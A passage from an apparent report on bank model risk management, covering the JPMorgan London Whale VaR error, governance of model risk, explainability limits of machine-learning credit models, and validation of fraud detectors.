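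JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss is the best-documented case for testing the criticism, because a risk model failed at the same time as the bank's other controls. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. A team in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The team's positions grew so large that other traders nicknamed one of its members the London Whale. The bank lost more than $6 billion and paid about $1 billion in fines.

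JPMorgan Chase set up its own task force to examine what went wrong, and the bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) conceded that the office's judgement, execution and escalation had been poor. Fortune (2013) noted that the task force's later report put much of the blame on junior staff and on executives who had already left. Michael Cavanagh, who led the review, had been promoted in the management shake-up that followed the losses. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also held an inquiry. Its *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the staff of both parties, is the better guide to what senior managers knew.

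The model at issue calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should not exceed on, for example, 95 days out of 100. In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit, and managers raised the limit temporarily while the bank approved a new model. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their risk.

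Part of the new model ran on spreadsheets, and one of them contained a simple error. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates:

(new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

It divided by their sum instead:

(new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the first formula gives a change of 40% and the second gives 20%. The error therefore halved the measured movement wherever it occurred, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The task force could not establish how much this lowered the total VaR, so the error may explain only part of the overnight fall.

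The table separates the model's faults from the rest.

| Area | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | The formula was wrong, and staff copied data into spreadsheets by hand |
| Approval of the model | Reviewers knew the spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model before the office had automated them |
| Limits | The office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in four months, and managers raised limits or let the breaches continue |
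| Escalation | Another risk gauge projected a loss of $6.3 billion in February, and a senior risk manager dismissed it |
| Governance | The office's risk committee seldom met, its chief risk officer was new to the job, and some risk managers felt too dependent on the office to challenge it |

The risk manager called the projection of $6.3 billion "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*, but it turned out to be close to the actual loss. Another measure, which tracked the portfolio's sensitivity to credit prices, was also far over its limit by February. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's findings, says that Ina Drew, the head of the office, agreed to raise that limit and wrote that she had no memory of it.

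A correct VaR figure would probably not have prevented the loss. It would have kept the office above its VaR limit, but the same managers were already raising or ignoring limits on other measures that worked. The faulty model still did damage, because VaR was one of the figures the bank's top executives followed and the bank published. The error removed a warning from the people best placed to overrule the office.

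The case only partly supports the view that model risk specialists are too separate from everyone else. The reviewers belonged to the bank's risk function, much as validators do at most banks in the RMA's survey. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed their work under pressure from the office, which is a failure of independence. The office's risk managers could see the other warnings, so lack of information was not their main problem.

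A more integrated report could still have helped. In February, the new VaR had halved while other measures of the same portfolio were rising far above their limits. Anyone who saw these figures on one page would have had to ask which was wrong, but a validator who looked only at the model or an executive who looked only at VaR would not have seen the conflict.

The model change also had legal consequences that testing its accuracy would not have revealed. According to an article reproduced by Better Markets, the bank's chief financial officer later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the bank had not needed to disclose the change earlier because it had gone back to its old model by May. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records concerns that investors had not learned enough about the bank's risks. A lawyer who knew in January that the new model would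 halve a published figure could have asked then whether the bank should disclose the change.

### Does separation protect independence?

The main reply to the criticism is that banks deliberately separate model risk teams to protect validators from pressure by the business. On this view, effective challenge requires accepting some distance.

Bennett goes further and argues that model risk teams are often too close to the rest of the risk department. The chief risk officer uses models to measure the bank's risks and is responsible for many of those models. If the same person also sets the validators' pay and budgets, the validators have a reason to go easy on the risk department's models. Managers can also apply gentler pressure by telling a critical validator to be more "collaborative". Bennett's argument suggests that validators may be compromised at the 88% of institutions where MRM reports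 to a senior risk manager, although another critic would see those institutions as well integrated.

Bennett proposes that the head of model risk report directly to the board's risk committee, as the head of internal audit reports to the audit committee. Validators could then criticise the chief risk officer's models more safely, and could take their concerns to the committee if an executive ignored them. But the team could lose touch with the risk department's everyday decisions, and a board committee that meets a few times a year cannot settle every dispute. Bennett therefore also suggests a committee of senior executives that meets more often, with members leaving the room when it discusses their own models.

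Distance from the business can also keep validators from learning about models, because they depend on the business to tell them what it is using. Bennett once asked a group of model risk officers whether anyone had tried to hide a model from them or had claimed that a tool was too simple to count as one. Nearly all said yes. People are more tempted to do this when validators seem like outsiders who cause delays. Bennett wants validators to attend the committees that use models to make decisions, such as the credit committee, so they learn which models matter and how people use them.

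The reply is right about who should judge a model, but it does not justify sharing the judgement with only a few people. The validator of the business loan model should decide alone whether the default forecast is sound. The finance department then needs to know whether the bank has set aside enough money, and the legal department needs to know whether the published accounts are wrong. Telling them does not weaken the validator's independence, but letting the people who will bear the consequences change the verdict before it goes out would. A bank can guard against that by recording the validator's original rating and requiring a written reason from anyone who overrides it.

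### What integration would look like

A bank can start by including model risk in its risk appetite. The 2015 paper *Model risk* adapts the idea of risk appetite to models, and Garro, in *The evolution of model risk management processes*, wants banks to monitor model risk in line with their appetite for it. A meaningful limit is hard to choose. Suppose a bank has 40 models and lends $5 billion a year, and the model that decides $1 billion of its business lending has a serious fault that nobody has fixed. Only 2.5% of the bank's models are faulty, but 20% of its lending depends on a faulty model, so a limit based on the number of faulty models would understate the problem. If the board had capped the share of lending that depends on faulty models at 10%, it would have to restrict the model, pay for a quick repair or openly accept the extra risk.

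Banks do not always stay within such limits. *Enterprise risk management (ERM)*, Risk.net's page on a 2026 study of 52 banks, reports that four in five had breached their risk appetite in the past year. The banks that reported no breaches had fewer limits. A breach can be a healthy sign if the limit is strict and the board responds, so the response to each breach matters more than the number of breaches.

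Board reports could also compare the range of reasonable estimates with the board's limits. For the business loans, the model's own forecast is a comfortable $1 million below the $9 million cap on expected losses, but the forecast from the most pessimistic of the three reasonable models is only $200,000 below it. The board can see from this that it should be careful about approving more lending, even if it doesn't understand the models.

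The London Whale case suggests another rule for these reports. When a new model changes an important risk figure by more than, say, 10%, the bank could show the old and new figures side by side for several months and explain the difference. JPMorgan's directors would have seen $132 million next to $66 million. This adds little work, because the bank usually has to run both models for a while already to check the new one.

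The risk register lists what could go wrong at the bank and who is responsible for each risk. It should record what happens to the bank if a model fails, while the models themselves are listed in a model inventory. The entry below covers the outside supplier that mistakenly counts some companies' sales twice.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Supplier overstates companies' sales |
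| Models affected | Business loan model and early-warning model |
| Financial effect | Losses of $20 million or more if both models fail together |
| Legal effect | The bank may have to correct its accounts because it set aside too little for bad loans |
| Effect on reputation | Local newspapers report on companies that failed under loans they could not afford |
| Strategic effect | The plan to expand business lending relies on a default rate that is too low |
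| Person responsible | Head of business lending |
| First response | Stop automatic approvals and send applications to loan officers |

A validator could fill in the first two rows but would need colleagues from finance, law and communications for most of the others, so completing the entry itself helps integrate model risk management with the rest of risk management. The bank should do this only for its most important models, since people would soon stop reading a register with hundreds of such entries.

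Some regulators already make chief risk officers and boards responsible for model risk. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires the chief risk officer to ensure that the institution identifies, understands, reports and reduces its model risk. The board or its risk committee must approve material modelling decisions, and the board must receive adequate information about model risk. Requiring approval gives directors a clear duty, but directors who do not understand a model may approve whatever management recommends.

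Rehearsals are a cheaper way to test the arrangements. Toye Scott and colleagues recommend scenario planning, though they acknowledge its results are hard to measure. A bank could gather the people named in the register and tell them that the loan model has been wrong since March. Someone would have to decide within the hour whether to keep lending, while others worked out how many loans to review, whether to tell the regulator and what to say to customers. The exercise might reveal that nobody present has the authority to switch off the model, a serious weakness that a validation report would not show.

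## What opaque machine-learning models do to validation

A bank can respond to a model's faults only if its validators find them. This is harder with many machine-learning models because they are opaque, meaning that people cannot readily follow how they get from inputs to output.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Some models are opaque because somebody keeps their details secret. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or method. A bank may also hide a model's details from its own staff. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with employees of three Dutch banks and two supervisors, describes a bank that used a simple model to give each mortgage a traffic-light colour. The bank hid the details from the employees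 who saw the colours so that they could not game the system.

A model can also be opaque because the reader lacks expertise. A loan officer who has never studied statistics may learn little from a formula that any validator could read in minutes. Souza (2022), who worked at the Dutch bank ING when writing the paper *AI model risk*, wants the committees that oversee models to include people who understand AI, partly to stop committees from rejecting models just because they don't understand them.

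Other models are so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow them. A better contract can overcome secrecy and training can overcome a lack of expertise, but neither makes a very complex model understandable. For example, if a vendor gives a bank the code for a large machine-learned credit model, the bank's validators can run any test they like but still can't work out how the model reaches its results.

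### Where the review of a model's design breaks down

Most traditional credit models are logistic regressions. One Dutch bank in Kuiper and colleagues' study used one with 10 to 15 variables to predict mortgage defaults for its capital calculation. The formula is:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is an input, and each b is a coefficient the developers estimated from past loans. The left side is the log-odds. If the coefficient on missed payments is 0.4, each missed payment adds 0.4 to the log-odds, which raises a 2% probability of default to about 3%. A validator can read all 15 coefficients in one sitting and check whether each makes sense.

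A tree ensemble adds up the results of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's debt exceeds three times its profit. In the most popular version, the software builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose an ensemble has 2,000 trees with 63 questions each. A validator who spent one minute on each of the 126,000 questions would need 2,100 hours, about a working year. Even then, the validator couldn't say how debt affects risk, because the effect depends on the borrower's other characteristics.

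| Step in the design review | Logistic regression | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the data suit the purpose | Works | Works, though there may be hundreds of inputs |
| Check the direction and size of each input's effect | Read the coefficient | Fails, because the effect differs between borrowers |
| Compare the assumptions with theory | Works, because they are few and explicit | Mostly fails, because the software chose the relationships |
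| Try extreme inputs | A few trials reveal the pattern | Each trial covers only one combination of inputs |
| Change an input slightly | The prediction moves smoothly | The prediction stays the same or jumps |
| Rebuild the model from its documentation | Copy the coefficients | Needs a file of every tree, or the original data, software and random settings |

If the data include enough loss-making companies, the ensemble can learn to treat their negative debt ratios separately, whereas with a logistic regression, a developer has to notice the problem. If the data include too few, the validator can't find the gap by reading the ensemble.

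Comparing predictions with actual defaults works equally well for transparent and opaque models, because it doesn't require reading the formula. But with an opaque model, the bank loses the chance to spot a bad assumption before it causes losses.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Explainability methods try to recover some of what the design review loses. The best-known, SHAP, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the contribution of input i as:

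φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The model has d inputs. S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the values of the inputs in S. The formula takes a weighted average of how much v(S) changes when input i is added to each possible S.

Suppose a model predicts a 2% default rate without an applicant's income or credit history, 3% with income alone, 5% with credit history alone and 9% with both. With only two inputs, the formula averages over the two possible orders of adding them.

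| Order | Points added by income | Points added by credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Credit history first | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The contributions add up to 7 points, the gap between 2% and 9%. Income alone adds 1 point and credit history alone adds 3. The other 3 points arise only when both are known, and the formula splits them equally between the two.

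Without the information about income, this applicant's predicted risk falls from 9% to 5%, a drop of 4 points, so the 2.5 points are not the amount by which a normal income would reduce it. The numbers also don't show that low income causes default, because the model has only learned that the two go together.

Calculating the numbers also involves choices. A model usually needs a value for every input, so the software replaces an unknown income with other people's incomes, known as the background data, and averages the predictions. Different background data can give a different explanation. For each input in a model with d inputs, there are 2^(d−1) sets to consider, which is 512 for a model with 10 inputs and more than 500 million for one with 30. For most complex models, the software therefore uses only a sample of these sets.

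LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the opaque model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the model's behaviour only for applicants similar to this one.

### Do explanations describe the model correctly?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did. FinRegLab, a US research group whose funders include JPMorgan Chase, worked with Stanford researchers to test whether explanations of credit models were faithful. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and models ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers used tools from seven companies and several free tools to identify the four main drivers of the prediction for each of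 3,000 applicants with a predicted default rate above 10%.

The researchers then ran two tests. In the first, they improved the four inputs a tool had identified and measured how far the predicted default rate fell. In the second, they checked whether the model would also reject applicants with similar values on those inputs. Some tools passed both tests, even on complex models, while others did no better than picking inputs at random.

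The successful tools all used SHAP and chose the inputs that raised an applicant's predicted risk the most. The others used LIME or ranked SHAP contributions by size regardless of direction, and did well only on simple models. For example, if a high income lowers an applicant's risk by 5 points and missed payments raise it by 4, a tool that ignores direction lists income as the main driver of the refusal. Two banks could therefore both report using SHAP when only one has useful explanations.

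These results show which tools were better but not whether the best were good enough, because the researchers did not know the true drivers of each prediction and could only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks. Their models had also been tested and revised much less than the models banks use.

Reasonable tests of an explanation's faithfulness can also contradict each other. Suppose a model predicts a 9% default rate if an applicant has a low income, a poor credit history, or both, and 2% otherwise. An applicant has both, and the explanation names only income. One common test keeps income and removes the other inputs. The prediction stays at 9%, so the explanation passes because income is enough to produce the prediction. Another test removes income and keeps the other inputs. The prediction again stays at 9%, so the explanation fails because income seems to make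 no difference.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two tests and a third can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. It concludes that the right test depends on what people will use the explanation for. A validator therefore learns little from a vendor's claim of "95% faithful" without knowing which test the vendor chose and why.

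### Do explanations stay the same?

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, changing only the 100 records used as the background sample. On a set of 45,000 borrowers, with a modern type of neural network, the most important input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On a smaller set of German loans, it stayed the same about 96% of the time. Explanations could be unstable even for predictions made with high confidence.

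A better method of choosing the background records reduced the disagreement only to 32%. Replacing the records with a few typical profiles made the runs agree much more closely, but the top three inputs then often differed from those that SHAP gave with the full background data. A bank could also make its explanations repeatable by always using the same 100 records, but that would only hide that another 100 might have given a different answer.

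More computation would probably help, but it is slow. Each of five runs on 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single specialised chip. The problem should be smaller for tree ensembles, where shortcuts avoid much of the sampling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes SHAP as computationally demanding "beyond trees". It also warns that people can manipulate SHAP, and that lenders can use LIME to make an unfair model look fair.

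### Do different methods agree?

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, found that SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs. But the model seems to have had only 17 inputs, so even two random lists of ten would share about six. The two methods also ranked the eight shared inputs so differently that chance could explain any agreement in their order. LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. On German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that SHAP and LIME shared only six of their top ten.

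The earlier FinRegLab tests were somewhat more encouraging. Tools that were faithful mostly agreed, and much of the remaining disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might point to payments that were 30 days late and another to payments that were 60 days late, but both are identifying late payments. Disagreement between SHAP and LIME may therefore mean that one of them works badly on that model, not that the model has no explanation.

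The experiments support using explanations to look for problems but not to certify that there are none. If SHAP shows that a credit model relies heavily on the day of the week when people apply, a validator has found something worth investigating. But a model may still combine inputs in ways that make no sense, even when SHAP shows that each input is sensible. A validator should also test the explanation tool itself, by repeating runs and checking whether changing the inputs it ranks as important changes the prediction.

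### Alternatives to explaining an opaque model

A bank can avoid the problem by choosing a model that people can read. A generalised additive model, for example, replaces each straight-line term of a logistic regression with a curve:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The validator can see from a graph of each curve, for instance, that risk falls steeply as income rises to $40,000 and barely changes after that. The explanation is the model itself, so it necessarily matches how the model works.

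This kind of model can err because it adds up separate effects. In the income and credit history example, a model that matched the predictions of 2%, 3% and 5% would predict 7.4% for an applicant with both problems, instead of the correct 9%. A developer can fix this by adding a term for the combination. A validator can check a handful of such terms, but hundreds would make the model opaque again.

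Some lenders compromise by restricting what an opaque model can learn. They can require, for example, that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. The validator then knows the direction of the effect, though not its size, without inspecting the model's decision trees.

Validators can also benchmark the opaque model against a simpler one and study the cases where they disagree. Suppose an ensemble approves 500 borrowers whom a scorecard would have refused because it estimated their default risk at above 4%. If 10 of the 500 default, a rate of 2%, the ensemble probably captures a pattern that the scorecard misses. If 30 default, a rate of 6%, the scorecard was probably right. Studying these cases is a good use of a validator's time because a bank gains nothing from the ensemble where both models make the same decision.

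The bank can also judge the model by its outcomes alone, without trying to understand how it works. This is reasonable for small decisions with quick results but much weaker for loans, because defaults are slow to appear and past outcomes may not reflect conditions in the next recession.

The 2026 guidance accepts interpretability measures or benchmarking for such models, but it names no methods and sets no standard for how good an explanation has to be. A bank could satisfy the wording with a single SHAP chart, which the experiments suggest would be poor evidence. Benchmarking is usually better for a credit model because actual defaults eventually show which model predicted more accurately.

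### What does a readable model cost in accuracy?

Opaque models do not necessarily predict better, though people often assume they do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists a limited capacity for complex signals as a drawback of readable models, but adds that claims about accuracy "must be tested, not assumed". FinRegLab's study did not assess the value of readable models.

One bank in the Dutch interviews had fewer defaults after it added a machine-learning model to its traditional system for consumer loans. However, the new model used customers' transaction data, which the old system lacked. The improvement may have come from the extra data, and a readable model might have achieved much of it with the same data. To measure fairly how much accuracy it loses by using a readable model, a bank has to give both kinds of model the same inputs and test them on the same later borrowers.

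Even a real gain from an opaque model has to be large enough to outweigh the added risk of error. If an opaque version of the business loan model avoided 10 of its 200 expected defaults a year without refusing more applicants, the bank would save $400,000. The earlier error in that model's default rate cost $2.4 million a year. The savings would disappear if opacity raised the yearly chance of such an error by 17 percentage points. That is a big increase, so a 5% reduction in defaults would probably justify an opaque model with good monitoring, but avoiding only one or two defaults a year probably would not.

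### Models that change before validators finish

Developers can set a machine-learning model to retrain automatically on new data every month or even every day. If validation takes three months and the model retrains monthly, the validators' report describes a version the bank no longer uses.

The 2026 guidance lets the timing and frequency of validation vary with how often and how much a model changes. Souza argues that banks should automate more of their validation, monitor such models continuously, and decide in advance which changes are large enough to need a new validation.

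The validators would approve the retraining procedure instead of each new version of the model. They would check where the new data come from, which settings the software may change, and which tests every version must pass before it goes live. The tests could cover ranking, calibration and the share of applicants whose decision changes. A person would review any version that failed a test.

If a bank compares each version of a model only with the previous one, small changes can add up undetected. If it lets up to 2% of decisions change each month, as many as 24% could change over a year without a failed test. The bank should therefore also compare each new version with the last one that people fully reviewed.

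Accuracy tests can also miss changes in how a model reaches its predictions. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 tree ensembles with the same settings but different random seeds on data from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. All 100 were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. The customer's credit limit ranked as the most important input in 96 of them. But one input of middling importance had 25 different ranks across the models, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

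The overall rankings were still very similar, so the finding is less alarming than the extreme case suggests. The ranks are averages over many customers, and the experiment did not test whether individual customers would get different explanations. Real retraining uses new data as well as new random numbers, so it would probably change the rankings more.

Credit models often don't need frequent retraining. A bank waits months to learn whether a borrower defaults, so a model retrained every day learns very little from one day to the next. Banks can therefore freeze a credit model between validations. Freezing a fraud model is harder because criminals keep changing their methods.

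### Reasons for refused borrowers

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the main reasons. According to the official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that the regulation describes more than four reasons as unlikely to be helpful.

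The duty to explain is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their credit or find errors in their records. An explanation that misstates how the model reached its decision defeats both purposes.

The rules on complex models have changed recently. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders could not use the excuse that their technology was too complicated to understand, and warned that explanations based on an approximation of a model might not be accurate enough. The bureau withdrew that statement in 2025. In April 2026 it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it harmed one group much more than others. Lenders must still give accurate reasons.

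Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed using a version of SHAP to produce the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent. The method groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand. It then compares the applicant with a reference applicant the bank would approve, divides the difference in their log-odds among the factors, and reports the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues show how this can hide the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together.

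| Factor | Contribution under the method | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the applicant would have no reason to check that figure, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either named problem. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem in this case, but a model with hundreds of inputs can easily have more than four important factors.

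Ranking factors by the last column can also miss reasons for a denial. If a model applies the same penalty for having either or both of two problems, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a lender should treat such combinations. They do see good reason to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' method allows this comparison, though their own example used a much stronger applicant.

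A short list of reasons for a denial, even an accurate one, may not teach applicants much about how to get approved. FinRegLab asked the companies for changes that could get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year. For complex models, changing a few inputs was often not enough, because each had only a small effect. US law does not require lenders to show applicants how to get approved.

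O'Shaughnessy argues that the duty makes lenders cautious and may lead them to prefer readable models for important decisions. That preference is sensible. With a scorecard, the bank can read the reasons from the points the applicant lost, and it only has to judge which reference applicant to use. With an opaque model, the bank also has to defend its choice of explanation method, and an applicant who reapplies after the bank retrains the model may get different reasons for the same record.

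### Banks have used black boxes for decades

Some people think the worry about opacity is exaggerated because banks have long used models they can't inspect. Lenders have relied for decades on credit scores whose exact formulas the vendors keep secret. Souza says validators can treat an AI model they cannot explain like a vendor's model, by analysing outcomes, testing its stability, varying the inputs and comparing it with other models. Loan officers are also opaque in a sense, since nobody can inspect their reasoning and the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

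A bank can use a model responsibly without reading it. But a vendor's own staff can read its secret scorecard, notice a strange coefficient and correct it, which nobody can do for an ensemble of 2,000 trees. Traditional credit scores also built up long records across many lenders and several recessions, which a new model does not have. Even so, relying on other firms' models has sometimes failed, as it did with the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis.

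Banks have also been slow to use opaque models where the rules are strictest. Kuiper and colleagues found that Dutch banks mostly used logistic regression to calculate capital. A supervisor explained that more complex models might not meet the requirements that others be able to trace and replicate a result. A bank also had to run a new model alongside the old one for at least three years before it could get approval, and the first bank to propose a new AI method could expect the approval itself to take at least 18 months. A model that is retrained every month could hardly meet these conditions. One bank thought more advanced models might perform better but was reluctant to try them because the process was so long.

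The study covers 21 employees in one country and is now five years old, so practice may have changed. The ECB advises separating developers from validators where machine learning is used heavily, which suggests that supervisors now expect some machine learning in capital models. The interviews also show that the written rules are only part of the explanation. The supervisors said that in principle they did not restrict any type of AI, and they were waiting to see what the banks would propose. The banks hesitated because they did not know what the supervisors would accept.

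## Models used outside lending, pricing and capital

Even a model that anyone can understand is hard to validate if the bank never learns whether its predictions were right. Most validation tests were developed for credit and pricing models, where conditions for testing are fairly good. The bank eventually sees whether a borrower repays or defaults, and what a contract pays out. Mistakes lose the bank money, so it can work out how much to spend on testing. Validators can also draw on theory and long records. For example, they know that more debt should make a company riskier, and they can compare an option's price with the prices of related contracts.

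Lending meets these conditions imperfectly, because a bank may need years to tell whether poor results come from the model or the economy. Other uses usually lack at least one of the conditions entirely.

| Use | Does the bank learn the outcome? | Who bears the loss? | Theory and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | Yes, though it can take years | Mostly the bank | Decades of both |
| Card fraud | Late, and rarely for blocked payments | The bank and its customers | Plenty of data, but criminals change their methods |
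| Money laundering | Hardly ever | Mostly victims of crime, and the bank if it is fined | Known schemes, few confirmed cases |
| Cybersecurity | Only for attacks it notices | The bank and its customers | Little theory, and new attacks may not resemble old ones |
| Marketing | Quickly, but not what customers would have done anyway | The bank, usually in small amounts | Plenty of data, weak theory |
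| Hiring | Only for the people it hires | Rejected applicants and the bank | Few cases, and no agreed measure of good work |

### Why most fraud alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles one million card payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
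| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, about 8%, are fraud. This doesn't mean the detector is bad. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest payments produces far more alerts than there are frauds. The share of alerts that are fraud is:

share = b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

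Here b is the share of payments that are fraudulent, c is the share of frauds the detector catches, and f is the share of honest payments it flags. Catching every fraud would raise the fraudulent share of flagged payments to only 9%. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% of honest payments would raise it to 47%.

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a detector. This detector classifies 98.99% of payments correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly, so a bank that chose by accuracy would pick the one that flags nothing.

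The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, avoids that mistake but can also mislead, because it does not depend on how common fraud is. This detector's AUC is 0.945 if "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores and ties count as half. It would still be 0.945 if half of all payments were fraudulent, although 99% of the alerts would then be right. A validator therefore needs to see the number of false alarms as well as the AUC.

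A better way to choose a threshold is to compare the losses prevented with the cost of false alarms. If the average fraud is $500, the detector prevents $450,000 of losses. If each false alarm costs the bank $10 in staff time and lost fees, the 9,990 false alarms cost about $100,000, so the detector saves the bank about $350,000. It would break even at about $45 per false alarm. But the bank's costs exclude most of what a blocked payment costs the customer, so a threshold that maximises the bank's savings will probably block too many honest people.

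### Missing and delayed outcomes

The table above counts every fraudulent payment, but in practice the bank learns about a missed fraud when the customer notices it, perhaps weeks later. Suppose that by the end of the month the bank has confirmed all 900 frauds it caught, but customers have reported only 60 of the 100 it missed. The detector then seems to have caught 900 out of 960, or 94%, instead of 90%. Recent results look better than they are because missed frauds are confirmed later than caught ones.

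It is even harder to find out whether a blocked payment was fraud. If the bank blocks all 10,890 flagged payments, cardholders will have no charges to dispute later. Some honest customers will call to complain, but others will use a different card. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants. A bank that labels every blocked payment as fraud and retrains the detector on those labels will train it to repeat its mistakes.

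One remedy is to release a random sample of flagged payments and wait to see which are fraudulent. Releasing 1% would let through about 109 payments, including 9 frauds costing $4,500. From a sample that small, the bank could only estimate that the true share of fraud is between about 3% and 13%. Releasing 10% would narrow the range to between 7% and 10%, but would cost $45,000. The bank could save money by releasing only small payments, but it would then learn nothing about large ones.

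A cheaper remedy is to message the customer and ask whether the payment is genuine. This works well for stolen cards but badly when a fraudster has talked the customer into making the payment, because the customer will confirm it.

### Adversaries who adapt

Criminals can test a bank's fraud model and change their behavior to evade it. A recession can ruin a credit model too, but it isn't a response to the model. Someone with twenty stolen cards can try payments of different sizes, find that the bank blocks only those above $600, and spend $590 on each of the remaining cards. A validator's estimate that the model catches 90% of fraud may therefore have been correct for last month's payments and wrong a week later.

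This also changes what a bank should disclose. An accurate explanation helps a refused borrower, but explaining accurately why a payment was blocked can show a fraudster how to avoid the next block. Validators still need full access to the detector. They can use it to have colleagues pose as criminals and try to evade detection, which is a test that past data cannot provide.

At a minimum, a bank should test a fraud detector on payments made after the ones it was trained on. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, shows how much difference this can make by splitting a public set of 590,540 transactions in two ways. The first split assigned transactions to training and testing at random. The second used the earliest 75% for training and the latest 25% for testing.

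| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.9205 | 0.8579 |
| Tree ensemble | 0.9021 | 0.9004 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.9289 | 0.8898 |

On the random split, the neural network rated an honest payment as more suspicious than a fraudulent one about 8% of the time, compared with 14% on later payments. A bank that relied on the random split would pick the weighted average, but the tree ensemble alone did better on later payments. Uddin tried two other ways of dividing the data by date and again found the tree ensemble the most stable.

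Uddin attributes the network's decline to changing fraud tactics, but the experiment did not test this. The tree ensemble was tested on the same later payments and hardly got worse, so fraud cannot simply have become harder to detect. The network may have learned short-lived patterns, such as how customers shopped in particular weeks. This would raise its score under a random split, because payments from the same weeks end up in both the training and test data.

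The data are also a benchmark rather than one bank's records, and 3.5% of the transactions are fraudulent. At that rate, 77% of the alerts from the detector in the worked example would be correct, instead of 8%. A vendor that demonstrates a product on such data can make its alerts look far more reliable than they will be in a bank.

In another experiment, Uddin removed one group of inputs at a time and retrained the model, a test that a validator could probably run without much theory. Removing the inputs on links between accounts lowered the AUC by 0.0294, while removing those on devices and identity raised it by 0.0010. The results show which data the model's performance depends on most, and therefore which data the bank should protect and monitor most carefully, though they don't prove that linked accounts cause fraud.

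### Money-laundering alerts

A bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects such reports for investigators. This generally applies to suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Because the bank needs only a suspicion to file, a report does not establish that anyone laundered money. The bank also can't ask the customer, because US law forbids it to reveal that it has filed a report.

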